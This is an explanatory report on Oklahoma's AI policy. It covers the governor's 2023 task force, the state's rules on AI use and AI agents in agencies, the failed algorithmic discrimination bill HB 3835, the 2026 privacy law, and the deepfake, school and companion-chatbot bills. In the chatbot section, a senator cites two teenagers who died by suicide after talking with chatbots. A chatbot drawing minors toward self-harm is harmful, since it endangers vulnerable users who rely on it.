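# Oklahoma's AI policy: the governor's task force, the algorithmic discrimination bill and later measures

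## The governor's 2023 order, the task force and the rules for state agencies

Oklahoma is a state of about four million people in the south-central United States. Kevin Stitt, a Republican, has been its governor since January 2019. The state constitution bars him from a third term, so he leaves office in January 2027. Focal News' *Oklahoma Lawmakers File First Bills for 2027 Session* (2026) names Governor-elect Mike Mazzei as his successor.

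The Legislature consists of a House of Representatives and a Senate, and it meets from February to the end of May. A bill starts in one chamber, whose leaders send it to a committee. If the committee votes it down or never takes it up, the bill dies without a vote of the full chamber. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and a bill that passes goes through the same stages in the other chamber. A bill can therefore pass the House easily and still die in the Senate because nobody there schedules a vote. Bills left over from an odd-numbered year carry into the next year's session, but those from an even-numbered year do not, so a proposal that failed in 2024 or 2026 needs a new bill.

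Most of Oklahoma's attempts to write AI rules into law ended at one of those points. The rules that state agencies follow today came instead from the governor and the Office of Management and Enterprise Services (OMES), which handles money, property, purchasing, personnel and computing for the rest of state government. Under the Oklahoma Statutes' *Chief Information Officer* (2023), the governor appoints the state chief information officer (CIO), who runs the information technology side of OMES.

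### Executive Order 2023-24

State agencies were using AI before Stitt ordered a study of it. An OMES (2023) standard on AI took effect on 3 July of that year. Slides for a legislative study that autumn, the Oklahoma Senate's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), list a chatbot, a project to read invoices by machine and an image-recognition trial for the transportation department.

Stitt signed the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023) on 25 September 2023. (The figures are the order's number, not a span of years.) It created the Governor's Task Force on Emerging Technologies and gave it until 31 December, a little over three months, to report to him and to the leaders of both chambers. He set five areas of inquiry:

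- principles and values for the development and use of AI in state government
- a governance framework covering data, the building and testing of models, their monitoring for performance, bias and security flaws, and the role of human overseers
- the training of current and future workers
- better government services
- more efficient government

Four of the five items on the list concern how the state itself should run, and the other concerns the workforce. The list does not include regulating private companies, although Stitt wrote in the preamble that Oklahoma needed to decide how to "consume and/or regulate" the technology. He emphasized savings, and in the State of Oklahoma's *Governor Stitt Announces AI Task Force* (2023) he spoke of using AI to "root out inefficiencies and duplicate regulations".

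The task force had eleven seats. Joe McIntosh, then the state CIO, chaired it. Five more seats went to the lieutenant governor, the secretary of operations, the interim head of the commerce department, the director of the state's science and technology centre and the chancellor of higher education. The leaders of the Senate and the House had one each, and Stitt filled the last three with people who knew about business, workforce development, emerging technologies, privacy or ethics. The official who already ran the state's AI projects therefore led the inquiry into how to govern them, and no seat was reserved for a representative of the people affected by those projects, such as benefit claimants or job applicants.

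Stitt also told the director of every agency under his authority to choose one employee to become an AI expert and to submit that person's name by 1 November 2023. The order included no standard for judging expertise and no funding for training.

### The task force's findings

The task force finished on 29 December 2023, two days early, with two reports. One covered state government, and the other, *Artificial Intelligence Supplemental Strategy to Support Businesses in Oklahoma* (2023), described how AI could help the state's economy grow. The main recommendation for government was to create the post of chief AI officer. According to KGOU's *How can Oklahoma address artificial intelligence* (2024), the officer would advise the governor, other elected officials and the agencies on AI policy, strategy and adoption, and would manage the technology's risks. The task force also proposed an oversight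 committee and three further task forces, and made suggestions for teaching AI in schools, colleges and universities.

The task force's argument about jobs drew the headlines. According to StateScoop's *Oklahoma AI task force recommends government workforce reduction in final report*, the members noted that 21% of Oklahoma's workers are government employees and recommended cutting "redundant" positions. They argued that public employers crowd out private ones. The state had about 65,000 unemployed people and about 100,000 vacancies, so a business that wanted to grow had to hire people who already had jobs, a fifth of whom worked for government.

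The arithmetic is correct. If every unemployed Oklahoman took a vacant job, 35,000 jobs would still be empty. That shows a tight labour market, but not that government made it tight. Some of those vacancies will be in government, and some are the normal gap between one worker leaving and the next arriving. A clerk who loses a state job also relieves the shortage only if she can do the work employers need, which may be nursing or welding. The argument also assumes that AI can take over the clerk's duties. In 2023, a chatbot, an invoice reader and an image-recognition trial were weak evidence for that. AI systems are far more capable now, which weakens this last objection but not the others.

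News On 6's *Gov. Stitt Wants To Replace Redundant Government Jobs With AI Technology* reported that Stitt would like to cut the government share of jobs from 21% to 13%. But the 21% includes federal and local employees, such as air traffic controllers and city firefighters, whom a governor can't replace with software.

In a workforce of 100 people with 21 in public jobs, reaching 13% means moving eight of the 21, or 38%, into private jobs. If only state employees can go, and the state employs fewer than eight of the 21, Stitt could dismiss every state worker and still miss his target. If the people he dismisses stop working, the total workforce shrinks too, and he would need to cut slightly more than nine. Local governments, which run the schools and most police forces, usually employ more people than the state does. The 13% figure is best read as a wish about the size of government in general,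 not as something an AI programme in the state's agencies could deliver.

### What came of the recommendations

The task force expired two days after it reported, leaving others to carry out its advice. OMES issued the first document, a strategy standard, in March 2024. In it, the state told agencies to use AI for administrative tasks and to improve services such as health care and education, and encouraged partnerships with private companies.

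The state took nearly two years to appoint a chief AI officer. OMES's *Tai Phan announced as State Chief AI and Technology Officer* (21 November 2025) described the appointment as fulfilling the task force's recommendation. Phan had joined OMES that March as chief technology officer, after a career in large companies. Dan Cronin, McIntosh's successor as state CIO, chose him.

The post differs somewhat from the one KGOU described in 2024. OMES has reminded agency heads that they must notify Phan early about any purchase involving AI and include him in the process, but Cronin has the power to approve or refuse the purchase. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) covers a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, which found that many states have created AI leadership roles without enough staff, money or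 authority.

Phan's main project is BEACON. The name first referred to what OMES called the state's "AI playbook", and the letters stand for bridge, educate, align, create, operate and normalize. By 24 July 2026, when OMES published *State of Oklahoma launches BEACON AI platform to advance government innovation*, it had become a shared platform with built-in security and data rules, on which agencies can develop their own AI tools. Two tools were in beta testing at the launch. One helps legislators and officials review administrative rules and find ones to simplify, which is close to what Stitt asked for in 2023. The other answers state employees' questions about purchasing policy.

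Neither tool makes decisions about members of the public, so both are sensible places to start. Adria Berry, the secretary of licensing and regulation, took part in the early testing and said the technology exceeded expectations, but OMES published no error rates or figures for time saved, so it is hard to judge how well the tools work.

OMES did not mention the oversight committee or the three further task forces when it announced Phan's appointment or when it launched BEACON. In practice, the CIO oversees the agencies.

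### One purchase under the OMES standard

The CIO's rules are in the *Use of AI in Oklahoma State Government Standard*, which took effect on 6 March 2025. Cronin approved the current revision on 29 July 2026. The standard applies to any system that uses AI "in whole or in part", including an AI feature in software that an agency already has. To see how the standard works, suppose a state health agency wants to subscribe to a program that summarises the medical records people send with their benefit applications.

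**Training.** Before any employee touches the program, she has to complete a foundational course on AI and sign an acknowledgement. Refresher courses follow.

**The AI review.** The agency then files a Project Initiation Request, an online form with separate options for an IT purchase, an AI review and an IT project, according to OMES's *Clarification on updated Project Initiation Request (PIR)* (2026). The AI review must take place before the agency acquires the program, and again before the agency renews or materially changes it. The agency describes what the program does, what data it will access, what other systems it connects to and what the output is for.

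The CIO reads the request and decides how much more scrutiny it needs, based on the risk. A tool that drafts job advertisements might need little, but one that handles medical records would need more, because federal health privacy law protects them. The CIO could demand extra contract terms, bring in the OMES lawyers or insist on signing the contract himself. He could also order a security review of the product, or an assessment against the AI risk framework of NIST, the federal standards institute.

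Every AI supplier needs a security clearance called an "authority to operate" before any state agency can use its system, regardless of risk.

The agency can buy the product only after these steps, and it must use a purchase order. Employees could previously buy AI products with the state purchasing card, a credit card for small expenses, but OMES ended this on 7 July 2026 (*AI products unavailable on P-card*, 2026). The change matters because many AI tools cost little enough to go on a card, and reviewers could easily miss a subscription bought that way.

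OMES acknowledges a gap at this point in the process. Agencies often buy through statewide contracts that OMES negotiated earlier, and some of these predate the state's standard terms for AI. They may not, for example, stop the supplier from training its models on state data. Passing the AI review doesn't change the contract, so the agency has to notice any missing terms and negotiate them itself.

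Once an AI program is running, employees must verify what it produces. The CIO can audit it at any time for bias, privacy and security, and may require an audit before renewing a multi-year contract. He can also withdraw his approval and cut off access. OMES gives the example of an agency that promises to use only public data and then enters other data.

The OMES standard says an agency "shall" dismiss an employee who puts federally protected data into a public or unapproved system. This would apply, for example, to a health agency employee who pasted an applicant's records into a free public chatbot. For most violations, the standard says only that an employee "may" face discipline, up to dismissal. The mandatory dismissal rule covers health, education, tax and criminal justice data, and it has no exception for honest mistakes. It could deter a lot of carelessness, but it could also deter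 employees from reporting their own violations immediately, which the standard relies on them to do.

A day after revising the general standard, OMES put into force a companion standard for AI agents, software that carries out tasks with limited human guidance. The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* sorts them into six levels of autonomy. At levels 0 and 1, the agent only observes or recommends, and the manager responsible for that line of work can approve it. At level 2, it prepares actions for a person to carry out, and a technical manager must also approve it. From level 3, where the agent acts on its own within set rules, to level 5, where it directs other agents, the agency's leadership and the CIO must both approve it. Agents at level 3 and above also need continuous monitoring and an entry in a statewide registry. Agencies that already had such agents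 had to bring them into compliance within 90 days, by 28 October 2026, or suspend them.

If the health agency's program began to route applications to different offices, it would reach level 3, but it still would not be allowed to decide them. A human must approve any agent's action before it affects a person's eligibility for benefits, a licence or a job, and no agent may approve benefits or make a hiring decision on its own. When an agent handles benefits or payments, its logs must let an outsider reconstruct each consequential action.

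These rules are serious, and on agents they are more detailed than one might expect from a state that has passed so little AI legislation. However, the levels measure how freely the software acts, not how much is at stake for the person concerned. A program that summarises medical records sits at level 0, yet if it leaves out a diagnosis and an official relies on the summary, the applicant may lose her benefits. The AI review should catch some of these problems because it considers the data and the intended use. But neither standard gives the applicant a right to know that AI was involved or a way to challenge the result.

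The rules bind only the agencies, boards and commissions under the CIO's authority, along with their suppliers. OMES encourages other state bodies to adopt the general standard but doesn't require it. The CIO can amend that standard at any time. Because the governor appoints the CIO, all of these rules could change without a vote within a few months of Mazzei taking office.

### Three attempts to put such duties into statute

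A statute would fix that last problem, because only the Legislature could undo it. In 2024, legislators proposed HB 3828, which would have required agencies to keep inventories of the AI systems they use and carry out impact assessments, written evaluations of what a system is for and what harm it might do. The bill did not become law. HB 3835, the discrimination bill of the same year, would have covered public agencies as well as companies. OMES has since adopted an agent registry on its own, but it is narrower than the inventory in HB 3828. It leaves out every agent below level 3 and all AI that isn't an agent. OMES intends the registry for audits and incident response and has no duty to publish it.

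HB 3545, a 2026 bill by Representative Cody Maynard, listed things that agencies must not do. Maynard is a Republican who chairs the House committee on government technology. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), the bill would have restricted high-risk uses such as manipulation and unlawful discrimination by automated classification. LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3545* (2026), a bill tracker's entry, also lists real-time biometric identification without valid cause, which would include picking faces out of a crowd. The bill also called for human oversight. OMES's rules overlap with much of the bill, but they address discrimination mainly through principles and audits at the CIO's discretion, whereas Maynard wanted to prohibit it.

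The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) records that Maynard's own committee approved HB 3545 unanimously in February. The bill had passed the full House by 12 March, but LegiPlex shows no further step. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that nearly all of the Legislature's efforts to regulate AI had stalled. HB 3545 seems to have been among them, held up in the Senate.

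The newest and bluntest attempt, still pending, is a bill that Representative Tom Gann, a Republican from Inola, filed on 18 November 2026 as the first House bill for the 2027 session. *Oklahoma lawmaker files first bill for 2027* (Ramos, 2026) describes it as a ban on public entities using automated surveillance systems. Its main target is the licence-plate reader, a roadside camera that records passing cars with the time and place, so that police can later search for where a car has been. These are often called Flock cameras, after the company that sells them. *Oklahoma Lawmaker Files Bill to Ban Government Use of License Plate Readers* (Focal News, 2026) gives the bill's number as HB 1001 and lists two exceptions, one for the state's turnpike authority and one for officers who get a warrant for data that a private party holds. Gann expects most existing cameras would have to come down.

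His timing is good. In October, a federal judge found that a deputy had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by using Flock cameras in a case that began with a traffic stop, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). Oklahoma City residents spoke against the cameras at a council meeting in August, but the council approved the contract anyway. Mark Nelson, president of the state's Fraternal Order of Police, told Focal News that plate readers help officers find suspects. He asked for people who search the data to be held accountable, rather than for a ban.

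Gann's bill would also cover cameras used by city police departments and county sheriffs. OMES's AI review and agent registry don't apply to those cameras, because police departments and sheriffs are not agencies under the state CIO. Gann says he has spent four years on the issue and believes the bill will pass. The session opens on 1 February 2027, and a new governor would sign or veto the bill.

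## HB 3835 and the attempts to outlaw algorithmic discrimination

Gann's bill and the OMES rules cover public bodies' use of technology. But private companies decide who gets most apartments, jobs and loans, and many use software to do it. Oklahoma's most detailed attempt to regulate those decisions was HB 3835, the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representative Arturo Alonso-Sandoval, a Democrat, introduced in 2024. Civil rights law already forbids landlords to reject applicants because of their race, whether they make the decision themselves or leave it to a program. HB 3835 would have required landlords who use such a program to assess it every year for the risk of discrimination, and would have given rejected applicants a new way to sue.

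### The tools and decisions it covered

The bill applied to AI systems that someone had specifically developed and marketed to make consequential decisions, or to be a "controlling factor" in them. It also applied to systems that someone had specifically modified for that purpose. The bill's term for all of these is automated decision tools. A decision was consequential if it had a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to one of the following, or on its cost or terms:

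- work, including hiring, dismissal, pay, promotion and some automated assignment of tasks
- education, including admissions, financial aid and the detection of cheating
- housing, including short-term rentals
- essential utilities, such as electricity, water, internet access and transport
- family planning, adoption and assessments for child protective services
- health care and health insurance
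- financial services, such as mortgages and credit
- criminal justice, including risk assessments for pretrial hearings, sentencing and parole
- legal services, including private arbitration
- voting
- benefits, services and penalties

A landlord who buys a program to score rental applications is a deployer, and the software company that made it is the developer. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both. Public agencies could also be developers or deployers.

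Algorithmic discrimination meant unjustified differential treatment or impacts that disfavoured people because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability. The tool only had to contribute to the difference, so a landlord could not avoid liability by showing that another cause also contributed.

### The yearly assessments

Every deployer would have had to write an impact assessment each year for each tool it used. The assessment had eight items:

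1. the tool's purpose, intended benefits and uses
2. what the tool produces, and how the deployer uses that to reach a decision
3. the types of personal data the tool collects and processes
4. how far the deployer's use matches the use the developer intended
5. the reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination that the deployer knows about
6. the safeguards against those risks
7. how a person uses the tool or monitors it
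8. how the deployer has checked, or will check, that the tool is valid or relevant

Item 5 is weaker than it looks because it covered only the risks a deployer knew about, so one that never investigated would have had less to report. Nothing on the list required a landlord to compare how often the program accepts applicants from different groups, which is the obvious way to find out whether it disfavours one of them. The check in item 8 tests whether the score predicts what it should, such as unpaid rent, but a score can do that reasonably well and still be unfair to some people.

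The developer's yearly assessment had to cover six items. Like the deployer, the developer had to describe the tool's purpose, outputs and data. It also had to assess the risks of discrimination from intended use and foreseeable misuse, describe what it had done about the risks it knew of, and explain how a person should use or monitor the tool.

The bill also required a developer to give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the types of data used to train it, and how the developer had tested its validity and explainability before sale. The developer had to publish a summary of the types of tools it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

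Both sides had to write a new assessment as soon as feasible after a "significant update", meaning one that materially changes the tool's main use or expected outcome. A bug fix would not count, but turning a program that checks applicants' income into one that predicts whether they will damage the flat probably would.

### Small deployers and enforcement

The bill exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees, unless their tool affected 1,000 or more people a year. A landlord with 40 employees would be exempt if his program screened 300 applicants a year, but not if it screened 1,200.

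Counting the people affected as well as the employees makes sense, because a small company can use software to turn away many people. But deciding who counts as affected could be awkward. If a program affects everyone who would have lived in the flat, 300 applications from families of four amount to 1,200 people, and a landlord who would otherwise be exempt loses the exemption.

The attorney general could ask for any assessment but had to keep it confidential. The office could sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but only after sending written notice and allowing 45 days to fix the violation. A company could therefore skip its assessment, wait for the notice, write one within 45 days and avoid the lawsuit.

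Unlike the bill's paperwork requirements, Section 8 forbade a deployer to use a tool that results in algorithmic discrimination, and it let people harmed by a violation sue. The cure period applied only to the attorney general's suits, so a rejected applicant could have sued immediately. There is a good reason for this difference, because a landlord can produce a missing document in 45 days, but by then he has rented the apartment to someone else.

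### Where the wording came from

HB 3835 is nearly identical in wording to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2023), which seven legislators filed on 14 December 2023. Much of the Washington bill's text matches AB 331, the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), from earlier that year. All three bills share basic definitions and most of the items in the assessments.

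Where Washington's and California's bills differ, Oklahoma's follows Washington's, with the clear exception of the 999-person test, which appears in California's bill alongside a 25-employee limit. Washington's bill would have excused any deployer with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments, however many people its tool affected. Alonso-Sandoval or his drafters probably started from Washington's text and borrowed the test from California's, although the bills could also share a common template. Oklahoma's remedy also differs from Washington's, which would have sent victims of discrimination through the state's existing civil rights law, which includes complaints to a human rights commission.

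California's bill was much stronger. Deployers had to tell people, before or when using a tool on them, that they were using it and what it was for. If the tool alone made the decision, people could ask for another process where that was technically feasible. Deployers and developers also had to run a governance programme with a named employee in charge, and to send every assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days. Failing to send one carried a fine of up to $10,000, and each day of using the tool without having sent it was a separate violation. HB 3835 dropped all of these provisions, most of which would have helped the people the tools were used on.

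None of the three bills became law. California's failed on 1 February 2024. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that Washington's got no further than a hearing on 19 January. For Oklahoma's bill, LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) lists one sponsor, a referral to the Rules Committee on 6 February 2024 and no later action. Republicans hold large majorities in both Oklahoma chambers, so a bill with a single Democratic sponsor was likely to struggle.

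HB 3835 had no recorded hearing or vote, so very little evidence shows what Oklahomans thought of it. The debate over similar bills is better documented. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the NAACP's California-Hawaii conference and Oakland Privacy supported AB 331, while nineteen business trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The committee's analysts liked the idea of making developers and deployers examine their own tools, because they know those tools best. Oklahoma businesses might not have fought HB 3835 as hard, since it required less.

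The most useful criticism came from Matthew Scherer, who leads work on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. In *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951* (2024), he told Washington's legislators that their bill was among the weakest of its kind in the country and would do more harm than good. He objected mainly to provisions that Oklahoma's bill shares.

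### A rejected applicant's chances

Suppose the landlord with 1,200 applicants turns down a woman who thinks she was a good candidate. Under HB 3835, she would first have trouble finding out that he had used a program. The bill didn't require him to tell her before or after the decision, explain it, or let her appeal to a person. The developer's public summary would list the types of tools it sells, but not which landlords use them. Scherer considered this a fatal flaw, and he pointed out that the attorney general would have the same problem, since an official who doesn't know which companies use these tools can't tell whose assessments to ask for.

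If she did find out, the landlord could reply that the program only makes recommendations and that his staff make the final decision. The bill covered a tool only if it was meant to make the decision or be a controlling factor in it, and it did not define "controlling". Scherer noted that people often defer to a program's recommendation even when they know nothing about its accuracy. He also compared "controlling factor" with the standard in employment law, under which a decision is unlawful if race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

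The word "specifically" in HB 3835 is a bigger problem now than it was in 2024, because a landlord today can paste rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank them. Nobody developed and marketed that chatbot specifically to choose tenants, and typing in a question doesn't clearly modify it. The bill may not have covered the landlord, even if he followed the ranking exactly.

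Next she would have to show discrimination. Suppose her ethnic group and another each make up half of the 1,200 applicants, and the program accepts 252 people from her group (42%) and 360 from the other (60%). The ban in section 8 depends on results, so she would not have to prove that anybody meant to discriminate. But it covers only "unjustified" differences, and the bill did not define that word.

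If a landlord's screening program relies on income and an applicant's group earns less on average, the landlord will say that the resulting gap in approvals is justified. She might answer that a record of paying rent on time predicts just as well and excludes fewer people like her. Federal employment law has a procedure for this kind of argument. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. HB 3835 had no equivalent, so Oklahoma's judges would have had to work one out case by case. Until they did, neither landlords nor applicants would have known whether such practices were legal.

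Even if she won, she would win only against the landlord, because section 8 did not bind developers. That is partly reasonable, since the landlord chose the program and decided what to do with its scores. But the developer may have a hundred customers, and it could find a bias in their combined data that no single landlord has enough applicants to notice. A large landlord might negotiate a contract that requires the developer to pay any judgment against him, but a small one probably could not.

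Scherer's claim that such a bill would do more harm than good still seems too strong for Oklahoma, which had nothing comparable to lose. Landlords would have learned things from the developer's documents that they may not have known to ask about. An applicant who got her case into court could probably have demanded the landlord's own copy of his assessment, because the confidentiality rule covered only the copies sent to the attorney general. The bill would have helped a few determined people with good lawyers, but most of the others would never have known they had a claim.

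### A bill of rights and an AI council

HB 3453, from the same session, took a simpler approach and got further, passing the House. Three Republicans sponsored it: Representatives Jeff Boatman and Daniel Pae and Senator Todd Gollihare. The Southwest Ledger's *Proposed Oklahoma Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bill of Rights* lists the eight rights the bill would have given Oklahomans. One was freedom from algorithmic bias that discriminates based on age, race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait. People would also have had the right to know when they were dealing with AI rather than a person, and when an AI model was using their data, with the option to refuse. Companies that put people's data into a model would have had to assess the risk of discrimination at least once a year.

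The right to know about data use, which HB 3835 did not include, might have helped the rejected applicant. The right to know that you are dealing with AI would not have helped her much, because the program scored her form in the background and she never dealt with it. The Southwest Ledger's summary mentions definitions of "real person" and "artificial intelligence", but no regulator, penalty or right to sue. This bill may have passed the House partly because a list of principles does not require any particular company to spend money. It never became law, and Ungovr's *Oklahoma*, an overview of the state's AI legislation, lists it as dead.

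A 2025 bill, HB 1916 (the Responsible Deployment of AI Systems Act), would have required everyone who deployed an AI system to classify it by risk and assess those risks, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB1916*. Qualified people would have had to monitor high-risk systems and validate their output. An Artificial Intelligence Council would have overseen compliance and reported to the Legislature. The bill also included a workforce programme and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out new products under relaxed rules while officials watch.

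This would have dealt with the chatbot problem, because HB 1916 did not depend on what a system's makers had built it to do. But the bill would also have covered a very wide range of systems. For example, a bakery would have had to classify a chatbot that answers questions about its opening hours, if only to record that it was harmless. LegiPlex shows the bill's introduction on 3 February 2025 and its carry-over into the 2026 session, but no progress after that. The bill expired when that session ended.

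### What the privacy law does about profiling

The law that did pass, SB 546, is a consumer privacy act with a few provisions on automated decisions. Stitt signed it on 20 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Major Data Privacy Bill Signed into Law* (2026) names the bill's authors as Representative Josh West, the House majority floor leader, and Senator Brent Howard, both Republicans. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, lists Alonso-Sandoval among the co-sponsors.

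The House approved the consumer data privacy bill by 84 votes to 4 and the Senate by 38 to 7 (Oklahoma Business Voice, *Oklahoma enacts Virginia‑style consumer data privacy law*, 2026). Business support helped it pass. The State Chamber, the main business lobby, had opposed many earlier privacy bills, but it helped to negotiate this one, which follows Virginia's law (State Chamber, 2026). The chamber wanted people to have to opt out of data processing, because this makes compliance easier.

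From January, Oklahomans can opt out of profiling that contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives decisions about lending, housing, insurance, health care, education, employment and criminal justice as examples, a list similar to the one in HB 3835.

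The act's exemptions remove most of this protection. According to White & Case's *Oklahoma enacts comprehensive data privacy law*, the act does not apply to financial institutions, health providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, universities, nonprofit organisations, or state and local government. So a person can't use it against a bank that scores her loan application, a hospital that ranks her for treatment, or a court that rates her risk of reoffending. A job applicant can't use it against an employer either, because the act protects people only in their individual or household lives. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, confirms that data on applicants and employees is exempt.

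Housing is still on the list, but the act does not cover a landlord with 1,200 applicants. It applies only to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Oklahoma consumers in a year, about one resident in forty. The threshold drops to 25,000 if a business makes more than half of its revenue from selling personal data. The act also exempts data regulated by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs many of the background reports landlords buy.

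A very large rental company might qualify, and its applicants could then tell it to stop profiling them. But they would have to find out about the profiling themselves. A company must clearly disclose that it sells data or uses it for targeted advertising, but for profiling it has only the general duty to state why it processes data. The company has 45 days to answer an opt-out request, or 90 if it needs the extra time, and most flats are rented sooner than that.

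If the company refuses, the applicant can appeal to the company and then complain to the attorney general. The appeal covers only the refusal of her request, not the decision about the flat, and McDermott's *Better sooner than later* notes that the act creates no separate right to have profiling explained or the result reconsidered. She can't sue either. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, after giving the company 30 days to fix the violation, and the penalty is at most $7,500 per violation.

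The act's closest provision to HB 3835 is its requirement for data protection assessments. A company must write one soon after it starts profiling people in a way that carries a foreseeable risk of, among other things, "unlawful disparate impact", which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. As in HB 3835, the attorney general can demand the assessment, which otherwise stays confidential. But McDermott points out that the duty covers only processing that begins on or after 1 January 2027, so a company may never have to assess a program that it was already running before then. The act also forbids companies to process data in ways that existing discrimination laws already prohibit, so this provision only adds a new enforcer.

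Colorado has also moved away from HB 3835's approach. On 14 May 2026 it replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new version drops the impact assessments. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law focuses instead on disclosures to people about adverse outcomes. HB 3835 left these out. The Colorado law also covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, a lower bar than being a controlling factor. It should take effect on the same day as SB 546, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

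## Deepfake, chatbot and school bills, and officials' views on federal preemption

Oklahoma's broad AI bills failed, but the Legislature has passed a few narrower ones. HB 1364 (2025) made it a crime to share fake sexual images of real people (deepfakes) without their consent. SB 1734 (2026) set rules for AI in public schools. The Legislature also passed HB 3244, which treats AI use as an aggravating factor in identity theft, and sent it to Stitt on 30 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Oklahoma-AI-Bills-April-2026* (2026). Bills on election advertising and children's chatbots did not become law, though some of the chatbot bills passed a chamber with no votes against.

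### Sexual deepfakes

Oklahoma already punished people who shared someone's private sexual images without consent. Stitt signed HB 1364 on 5 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill prohibiting nonconsensual sharing of AI-generated sexual images (HB 1364)* (2025). The law extended the crime to AI-generated images from 1 November.

The amended statute, reprinted in WomensLaw's *Nonconsensual dissemination of private sexual images*, covers a picture or video that appears to show a real person naked or in sexual conduct that never happened. Sharing it without effective consent is a crime if the sharer intends to harass, annoy, threaten, alarm or harm that person, or recklessly disregards the risk. Because intent to annoy is enough, a student who shares a fake of a classmate as a joke could well be guilty. Someone who makes such an image but does not share it does not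 commit this offence.

The penalties depend on what the offender did:

- For the basic offence, a misdemeanour, up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.
- For using an image, or the threat of sharing one, to gain something of value, up to five years in prison. A second such offence carries up to ten years and registration as a sex offender.
- For sharing three or more images within six months, up to ten years in prison.

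These penalties are inconsistent. A first-time blackmailer with one fake faces at most five years, while someone who posts three fakes out of spite faces ten. It is unclear whether sending one image to three people counts as three.

Under HB 1364, a court can order the offender to take the images down. Websites and phone companies aren't liable just because a user posted something. The bill sets no age limit for victims, and prosecutors can still bring charges under other statutes, including those on child sexual abuse material.

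### AI in schools

Stitt signed SB 1734, the *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act*, on 12 May 2026. Senator Ally Seifried, a Republican, wrote the law, which took effect on 1 July. It keeps school employees responsible for any decision they make with AI's help and bars them from using AI as the primary basis for grades, discipline, promotion or other high-stakes decisions. AI tools for students must suit their age and have a clear educational purpose.

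Every district must send parents a written notice at least once a year that lists each AI tool in use, its supplier, its purpose, the student data it collects and how far the district shares that data. Parents can opt a child out of student-facing tools at any time without academic penalty. Each school board must also adopt an AI policy before the 2027–28 school year.

The review rule will be the hardest to follow. It requires an employee to check what an AI tool produces before anyone uses it in teaching, feedback or assessment. A teacher can easily check a worksheet, but if 25 students each ask a maths tutoring program ten questions in a 50-minute lesson, the teacher would have 12 seconds to check each answer and no time to teach. The act was clearly written on the expectation that schools would use student-facing tools, so unless the state interprets "review" loosely in its guidance, schools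 won't be able to use live tutoring programs.

The opt-out doesn't cover tools that only teachers use, such as a program that helps mark essays. Voters may care more about those tools. Oklahoma Business Voice's *Oklahoma's AI moment* (2026) covers a March poll of more than 350 likely voters, in which 39% supported supervised use by students and 28% opposed it. On teachers using AI for planning, grading and paperwork, 28% were in favor and 28% were opposed.

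SB 1734 has no penalties and gives no remedy to a parent who never receives the notice, although the State Board of Education may write rules to implement the act. A reluctant district could also cite a clause stating that nothing in the act limits school boards' authority over "instructional methods or technology use".

### Two chatbot bills and one on personhood

Maynard, whose bill on state agencies' use of AI stalled in the Senate, also sponsored HB 3544, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. According to BillTrack50's *OK HB3544* (2026), the bill would have barred companies from knowingly offering these chatbots to anyone under 18 and required them to take reasonable steps to keep minors out. Companies would also have had to direct users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $2,500,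 or $7,500 if intentional.

The House passed the bill 96–0 on 25 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April. PRIA's bill tracker entry, *Oklahoma HB 3544* (2026), shows that on 21 April it joined the list of bills awaiting a floor vote, but it did not advance further.

Senator Warren Hamilton, a Republican, had a rival bill, SB 1521. He told the committee about two teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to KGOU's *Bill limiting AI access for minors advances from Senate tech committee* (2026). Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, 14, had used Character.AI. Hamilton's bill would have required companion apps to verify users' ages. It would also have barred companies from building chatbots with "reckless disregard" for the possibility that the chatbots would draw minors into sexual conduct, violence or self-harm, with fines of up to $100,000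 per violation.

The final version of HB 3544 excluded general virtual assistants. People usually think of ChatGPT as one, so the bill might not have covered the product Raine used.

The Senate passed SB 1521 by 43 votes to 0, and the House passed an amended version by 90 to 0 on 28 April. The Senate could have accepted the changes and sent the bill to Stitt, but PRIA's *Oklahoma SB 1521* (2026) shows that it read the amendments the next day and took no further action. Neither chatbot bill became law, although no member of either chamber voted against one on the floor.

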